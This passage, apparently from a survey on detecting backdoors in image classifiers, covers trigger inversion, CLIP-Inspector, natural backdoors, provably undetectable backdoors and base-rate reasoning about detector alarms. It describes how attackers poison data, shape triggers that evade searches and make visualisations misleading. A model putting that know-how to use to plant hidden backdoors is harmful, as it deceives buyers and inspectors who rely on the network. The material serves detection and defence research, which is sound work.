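The best team in each round reached an AUC between 0.86 and 0.93, so trigger inversion could rank networks well but not perfectly. The detectors' probability estimates were less consistent. TrojAI measured these by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes and equals 0.69 for a detector that always outputs 50%. Purdue's scores were 0.30 to 0.34. Indiana's score in August 2020 was 6.19, so its detector must often have given the wrong answer a probability close to 100%, even though its ranking was better than chance.

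The search is only partly responsible for the results. TopoTrigger, one of SRI's methods, runs the search several times, with a reward for finding different patterns and a penalty for patterns made of many disconnected pieces. It then passes measurements of the patterns to a second network, trained on labelled examples to recognise backdoored classifiers. Its accuracy rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of training examples.

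Given such examples, a detector may not need to search for a trigger. On networks from the September 2022 round, a simple classifier that used only the networks' weights reached an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.86 for trigger inversion. But this kind of classifier gives the inspector no trigger to examine. Reese and colleagues also found that weight-based methods became less effective on large networks, and they describe trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach in the programme.

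Trigger inversion assumes that the trigger is consistent and has a small effect on the network's features, and it needs a lot of computation and careful tuning. It can also fail when several triggers lead to the same class, as in the experiments of Guo and colleagues, or when the trigger resembles a harmless pattern in the data, because an inspector might then dismiss the result of even a perfect search.

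### Searching with unrelated photographs

Most of these methods use clean images of the classes that the network recognises. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) instead used 1,000 unlabelled photographs that showed none of the classes under inspection. It studied versions of CLIP that compare a photograph with a text for each class and choose the class whose text matches best. The supplier adapts CLIP to a customer's classes by training a small extra network that adjusts the texts to each photograph. The supplier can hide a backdoor in this network while leaving the rest of CLIP unchanged.

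CLIP-Inspector searches for a pattern that covers the whole image but changes no pixel value by more than 4 on the 0 to 255 scale. It maximises the average margin of the suspected class in about 32 steps, then tests the pattern on photographs it didn't use in the search. A class looks suspicious if the pattern works on many of these photographs and the search reached a large margin.

The researchers tested three objectives on the same kind of backdoor. Patterns optimised for the margin worked on 91% of images, compared with 81% for the softmax probability and 78% for the logit. The theoretical argument for maximising the margin in class synthesis therefore seems to apply to trigger search as well.

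The researchers tested CLIP-Inspector on 10 clean models and 40 backdoored ones, with four kinds of trigger. It classified 47 of the 50 correctly, missing two backdoors and flagging one clean model. It also named the right target class in 37 of the 40 backdoored models. Flagging every model would have given 40 correct answers, so AUC is a better measure than accuracy. CLIP-Inspector's AUC was 0.97, while Neural Cleanse's on the same models was 0.50, the same as guessing.

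However, the test suited CLIP-Inspector. One of the four attacks limited its trigger to the same 4 brightness levels as CLIP-Inspector's search, while Neural Cleanse looks for small patches. The other three attacks poisoned 10% of the training images, far more than a careful attacker needs. Each search also covered at most 50 candidate classes, which always included the target.

Jindal and colleagues also trained models to respond to the exact trigger but ignore slightly altered versions, so that patterns close to the trigger would give a search less guidance. The recovered patterns became less effective, but CLIP-Inspector still detected the backdoors. The real trigger lost more effectiveness than the recovered one, with its average success rate falling from 98% to 64%.

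### Comparison with whole-image synthesis

Basic class synthesis needs no images, and trigger search doesn't need many. FeatureRE works with ten clean images per class and becomes much less accurate with fewer. CLIP-Inspector uses 1,000 photographs, which can come from any source. Its patterns worked on 5% to 10% fewer images when it had 500 photographs, and on 50% to 60% fewer when it had 100. SmoothInv can work from a single photograph. An inspector without the training data can therefore usually still search for a trigger.

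Trigger search relies on stricter assumptions about the trigger than class synthesis does. The objective in class synthesis doesn't require the trigger to be small, to work on every photograph or to stay in one form, although an image prior can hide a trigger. Neural Cleanse and TABOR build such requirements into the search, so they fail on triggers that warp or filter the image. FeatureRE and UNICORN relax the requirement of a fixed patch, but they have to search a much larger space of possible changes, where they may also find solutions for a clean network.

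Searching for a trigger and synthesising a class can take similar amounts of computation. A trigger search runs a batch of photographs through the network at every step, while class synthesis runs only one image. But a detector such as MM-BD repeats its synthesis from 30 random starts, which takes about as much computation per step as a batch of 30 photographs. The number of classes, and of pairs of classes, has a larger effect on the total computation. K-Arm works on the most promising class first and switches to another if the mask stops shrinking, which reduced scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with methods that search every class in full. CLIP-Inspector scanned 50 classes in under an hour, while Neural Cleanse took six hours.

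It is least certain whether searching for a trigger gives a more faithful picture of it than synthesising the class does. For a simple patch, the search can show the position and part of the shape without class features around it. In the human study, however, people recognised patches more often in CPPN images of the target class than in the output of any single patch search. A recovered pattern can also work without looking like the trigger. CLIP-Inspector named the right class for eight of ten models with a warping backdoor, although it can only add a pattern to an image, not warp it.

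Retraining the models to ignore the recovered patterns reduced the real triggers' average success rate from 84% to 6%. This suggests that the recovered patterns have much the same effect on the network as the real triggers, even if someone inspecting them might see only faint noise. Jindal and colleagues offer image similarity as evidence of a faithful recovery. On a scale where 1 means identical, images with the recovered trigger scored 0.93 and images with the real one 0.96. This evidence is weaker because the scores appear to measure how little each trigger changes the photograph, and the limit of 4 brightness levels ensures that any recovered pattern is faint.

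## What does finding, or not finding, a trigger prove?

A pattern that reliably makes the network predict one class proves that the network has a weakness, but ordinary training can produce such weaknesses without an attacker. Finding no pattern is evidence only against the kinds of trigger that the search would probably have found. In both cases, the strength of the evidence depends on what the same search finds in clean networks.

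### A different pattern can work as well

A pattern that works on a backdoored network need not be the attacker's trigger. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, made new triggers for backdoored networks without knowing the originals or having any training data. They smoothed the classifier and put a denoiser in front of it, as SmoothInv does, and then proceeded as follows:

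1. Change some test photographs, within a generous Euclidean limit, until the smoothed classifier mislabels them.
2. Look through the results for suspicious regions, such as dense blobs of one colour.
3. Crop one of these regions, or fill a square with its most typical colour.
4. Paste the resulting patch onto other test images and count how many the network assigns to the target class.

The experiment used six networks that distinguish two or five ImageNet classes. The original trigger was a 30-pixel-wide square of random colours, and the new patches were the same size. In all six networks, the best new patch worked more often than the original. In one five-class network, it worked on 89% of images and the original on 73%. Random crops from the same altered photographs worked on only 8% to 20%, so a person's choice of region made a large difference.

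The new patches often looked nothing like the original. One network that sorted pandas from airplanes had a black-and-white trigger, which is hard to spot against a panda's colours. The altered photographs showed no obvious blobs, but two noisy crops from them worked on 89% and 83% of images, compared with 76% for the real trigger.

Comparing the best of several new patches with a single original favours the new ones. The poisoning was also heavy, with 400 to 1,000 poisoned images compared with 800 clean training images per class. In most of these networks, the researchers retrained only the last layer, so the earlier layers could represent the trigger only through features they already had, such as patches of strong colour. Other patches with the same features would work too. That can't be the whole explanation, because the method also worked on networks from the TrojAI programme. The new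 patches had average success rates of 99%, 95%, 88% and 82% on 20 backdoored networks from each of the programme's first four data sets.

Sun and colleagues then asked 15 people with a basic knowledge of machine learning to decide which of 50 TrojAI networks were backdoored. The five who used the smoothing method were right 89% of the time. Another five, who saw altered photographs made without smoothing, were right 68% of the time. The last five, who saw maps of the image regions that influenced the network, did little better than chance. Patches made by the smoothing group worked on 97% of images in backdoored networks and 6% in clean ones. A working patch can therefore be good evidence of a backdoor even if it isn't the exact trigger.

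A recovered trigger is poor evidence of what the attacker's trigger looks like. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) explains that some attacks hide the trigger among features of the source class, and an imprecise search tends to recover those features instead. An inspector who then searches security footage for the trigger, for example, could look for the wrong thing.

### Clean networks have triggers too

The clean networks of Sun and colleagues resisted patches that people cropped from a few altered photographs. Clean networks are much less resistant to a search that optimises the patch directly. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 downloaded, normally trained models, 40 of them image classifiers, for what they call natural backdoors. A natural backdoor is a fixed change to images that makes a clean network assign most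 of them to one class, although a person would still label them as before. When the change is a patch, it is also called an adversarial patch.

The researchers found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. In a VGG16, a standard convolutional network for ImageNet, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture caused the network to assign 94% of the 50,000 validation images to one class. On 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks, the most effective patches worked on 76% to 96% of images. The researchers accepted only patterns no larger than the triggers that attackers had planted in earlier work, so neither size nor success rate distinguishes natural triggers from planted ones.

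Very small patterns call for caution, because how small a pattern must be to look suspicious depends on how much freedom the search had. Zhao and colleagues found that patterns covering 1% of the image never worked on a clean ImageNet network, but those patterns were made of pixels from an existing picture. Tao and colleagues gave the search more freedom by letting it choose the colours.

The strength of the evidence also depends on the form of the trigger. The best warps Tao and colleagues found for the clean CIFAR-10 networks worked on only 32% of images on average. A warp that reliably forces a class would therefore be stronger evidence of an attack than a patch that does the same, but it is also much harder to find.

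Natural backdoors seem to come mainly from the training data. Tao and colleagues optimised patterns on three CIFAR-10 networks together, then tried them on networks of other designs trained on the same data. Most still worked more than 70% of the time, so the networks had probably learned the same misleading details. Reese and colleagues conclude that such shortcuts, like a network learning to associate cows with grass, make the distinction between a flawed network and an attacked one less clear.

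Whether a backdoor was planted or arose naturally does not always matter. Anyone who finds a natural backdoor can exploit it, so a buyer may want to reject or retrain the network whatever the cause. But the buyer needs to know the cause before accusing the supplier of sabotage.

### Can any test tell a trigger from a feature?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, in general, no test can tell whether a trigger was planted or occurred naturally in the training data. They added computer-generated hats to some of ImageNet's cat pictures and left the labels unchanged. The trained network then leaned towards "cat" whenever they added a hat to a picture of something else. But a data set could also contain cats in hats because people photograph their pets that way. If tampering and ordinary photography led to the same training images, they would also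 lead to the same network, and nothing in the images or the weights could reveal which had happened.

A feature of a class can act as a trigger, even in a classifier that no one has tampered with. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier output "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 networks more likely to output "deer".

The argument implies that every detector relies on an assumption about the attack or the clean data. Detection can still work, but it fails when the assumption is false. For instance, Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, and MM-BD assumes that the target class can reach an unusually large margin.

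Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average margin of the labelled class on images with feature $\phi$, for networks whose training data include $k$ other images with that feature. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more such image:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

A rare breed of dog is a strong feature because each extra picture of it helps the network noticeably, while grass is a weak one. The assumption compares the trigger with every other feature that occurs in the same number of training images, $p$. When the networks train on a random share $\alpha$ of the data, the trigger's strength at $k = \alpha p$ must exceed that of each of these features by some fixed amount.

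They defend the assumption by considering what a successful attack requires. The trigger must rarely produce the target class when the network is trained without poisoned images, but usually produce it when all of them are included, so the margin has to rise steeply somewhere in between. Suppose the target class's average margin on triggered images is −5 with no poisoned images and 7 with 600. The average gain is 0.02 per image, so at least one image must add 0.02 or more. If a natural feature were stronger than the trigger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to prefer finding the planted one.

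But the steep rise may not occur where the gain is measured. If the first 200 poisoned images in this example account for the whole increase, the gain at 300 is zero and the trigger looks like a very weak feature.

This happened in one of the eight attacks that Khaddaj and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10. They trained 100,000 networks per attack, each on a random half of the data, and used the results to estimate the trigger's strength on every training image. In seven attacks, this estimate separated poisoned from clean images with an AUC of at least 0.97. In the eighth, with 5% of the data poisoned, the AUC was 0.61. Half of the data still contained about 1,250 poisoned images, and by then adding more made no difference. When the researchers trained on 30% of the data instead, the AUC rose to 0.99. In this case heavy poisoning hid the backdoor, whereas light poisoning is the problem for detectors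 such as MM-BD. (Another attack at 5% caused no difficulty, so the poisoning rate alone doesn't determine when this happens.)

A more basic limit of the assumption is that a clean data set also has a strongest feature, so finding that feature can't show that anyone tampered with the data. Khaddaj and colleagues remove the most suspicious 10% of the images and retrain. In their first experiment, this raised accuracy on triggered images from 20% to 85% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 86.6% to 85.1%. That loss on clean images is reasonable for a defence, but someone who has only the finished network can't use the method.

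### Testing a candidate pattern

An inspector who has found a suspicious pattern can still gather evidence about where it came from. The experiments above suggest the following procedure:

1. **Apply the pattern to held-out images of every class.** None of these images should have played a part in the search. Record the success rate for each source class separately, because the backdoor may be one-to-one, as some were in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*.
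2. **Control for the patch itself.** Shuffle the pattern's pixels and paste it in the same places. If the shuffled version works about as well, its colours or the covering of the object may be responsible, and its shape is not.
3. **Optimise equally small patterns for the other classes.** Use the same search, the same photographs and the same number of steps. If the network has an effective pattern for every class, the candidate is unremarkable.
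4. **Repeat the search on a clean reference network.** Look for an equally small pattern that leads to the same class, and also paste the original candidate onto images and run them through the reference network.
5. **Remove parts of the pattern.** Blank out one piece at a time, keep the smallest part that still works, and see whether it resembles a feature of the target class, such as the antlers of a deer.
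6. **Retest the reduced pattern on fresh images.** The inspector has chosen it from many versions, and the winner's success rate on the old images is likely to be too high.

The table shows how the results might look for three CIFAR-10 networks. All the numbers are invented.

| Share of images assigned to the target class | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate, average over other classes | 94% | 94% | 12% |
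| Candidate, most affected source class | 98% | 97% | 91% |
| Best equally small pattern for another class | 35% | 90% | 33% |
| Best equally small pattern in the reference network | 38% | 92% | 36% |
| Candidate in the reference network | 5% | 71% | 4% |

Network A probably has an all-to-one backdoor. The pattern in network B is just as effective, but similar patterns exist for other classes and in the clean network, so it is probably a natural weakness. Network C may have a one-to-one backdoor, which an average over all classes would have hidden. Fooling a network on one class is easier than fooling it on all of them, so a fair comparison for network C must use patterns that were also made for a single source class.

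Small samples can mislead in the first step. A pattern with a true success rate of 50% will still work on at least eight out of ten images about 5% of the time. If ten images are tested for each of the 90 pairs of classes in a ten-class network, four or five such patterns could reach that score by chance.

The reference network should ideally be trained on the same kind of data as the suspect one, because natural triggers then tend to transfer between them. But Tao and colleagues optimised their transferable patterns on three networks at once, and a natural pattern found in a single network may transfer less well. A trigger's failure on the reference network therefore suggests, but does not prove, that it was planted. Conversely, if both networks were trained on the same poisoned public data, a planted trigger could work on both and look natural.

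*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025), a paper on language models, objects that anyone who has a clean model for the task could use it instead of the suspect one. This is fair if the two models are equally good. But a clean model can be smaller or less accurate than the suspect one and still be useful for comparison, and even after replacing the suspect model, an investigator may want to know whether its supplier cheated.

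### What an empty result means

A synthesised image without a trigger is weak evidence that the network is clean, partly because a network may process such images differently from real ones. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, measured this in Inception-V1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They synthesised images for its classes, ran them through the network, and compared each layer's activity with its activity on photographs. They measured similarity by rank correlation, which checks whether the same neurons are relatively active in both cases. They set the scale so that 1 is the average similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the average between photographs of different classes.

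In the first two-thirds of the layers, a synthesised image of a class, such as cats, was about as different from photographs of that class as photographs of other classes were. The similarity increased only in the last third. The network therefore gives synthesised images a high score for "cat" largely through different processing from the kind it uses for photographs of cats, and Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the images do not explain how the network processes photographs.

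They did not compare synthesised images with triggered ones. A trigger also raises the score in an unusual way, so a synthesised image could be unlike every photograph and still contain the trigger. But if a search can reach a high score without using either the class features or the trigger, the trigger's absence from the image is only weak evidence that the network does not respond to it.

Suppose an inspector knows which images get the highest and lowest possible scores from a function, and what those scores are. The inspector can guess the midpoint of the two scores for any new image and be wrong by at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no method can guarantee a smaller error, or even guarantee to tell whether the new image's score is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

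An example with two pixels, each between 0 and 1, shows why. Consider the scores

$$f(x) = 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2, \qquad f'(x) = 0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$$

Both reach their maximum of 1 when the two pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when the two pixels are black. Suppose $x_2$ is the trigger pixel. Turning it white on a black image gives a score of 0.1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, but an inspector who synthesises the highest- and lowest-scoring images gets the same two images in each case. This is the earlier problem with limits on pixel values, and a limit on the norm would avoid it.

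The theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't imply that synthesised images usually mislead. It also covers only what someone can learn from the two extreme images, and testing patterns on photographs as well gives more information. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthesised images to explore a network and form ideas about it, and using other methods to confirm those ideas.

Researchers have shown that someone who controls a network can make its visualisations misleading while barely changing its behaviour on ordinary images. An inspector who doesn't trust the supplier therefore can't treat an innocent-looking visualisation as proof that the network has no backdoor.

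Negative results also have a more general limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, if a mathematical problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard, a dishonest trainer can give certain simple classifiers a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with access to the weights and training data. The theorem concerns classifiers built on random features and a trainer who tampers with the randomness. It does not cover convolutional networks trained on poisoned photographs, and Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted by data poisoning would probably not be undetectable in this sense.

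For poisoned networks, how much a negative result proves depends on how reliably the search finds triggers. An inspector can measure this by planting known backdoors in copies of the suspect network and running the same search on them. If the search finds nine out of ten planted patch triggers but none of the warp triggers, then finding nothing in the original network is good evidence against a patch trigger but no evidence against a warp trigger.

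### How common backdoors are

The chance that an alarm is correct also depends on what share of networks have backdoors. Suppose a detector flags 80% of backdoored networks and 5% of clean ones. Measured false-alarm rates range from about 1% to almost 50%, depending on the detector. The table shows what happens when this hypothetical detector checks 10,000 networks. These numbers are invented too, since nobody knows what share of the networks in use is backdoored.

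| Share of networks with a backdoor | Backdoored networks flagged | Clean networks flagged | Chance that a flagged network is backdoored | Chance that an unflagged network is backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% | 17% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% | 0.02% |

Many published tests use equal numbers of clean and backdoored networks, as in the first row. If only one network in 100 has a backdoor, six out of seven alarms from the same detector are false.

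An alarm multiplies the odds of a backdoor by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here $0.80/0.05 = 16$. If 1% of classifiers have backdoors, an alarm raises the odds from 1:99 to 16:99, which is a probability of about 14%, as in the table.

A follow-up test can help a lot. Suppose the inspector runs the pattern-testing procedure on the 575 flagged networks in the 1% row, and it flags 72 of the 80 backdoored ones and 50 of the 495 clean ones. A network flagged by both tests then has a 59% chance of being backdoored. But the inspector has to measure the second test's false-positive rate on clean networks that the detector has already flagged. Many of these may have been flagged because of a strong natural trigger, which would make them more likely than other clean networks to be flagged again.

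If the detector raises no alarm, the odds of a backdoor fall in the same way. In the 1% row, the chance falls from 1% to 0.2%. If every backdoor were of a kind the detector finds only 20% of the time, as Yang and colleagues' best detector did with one-to-one warps, the chance would fall only to 0.84%.
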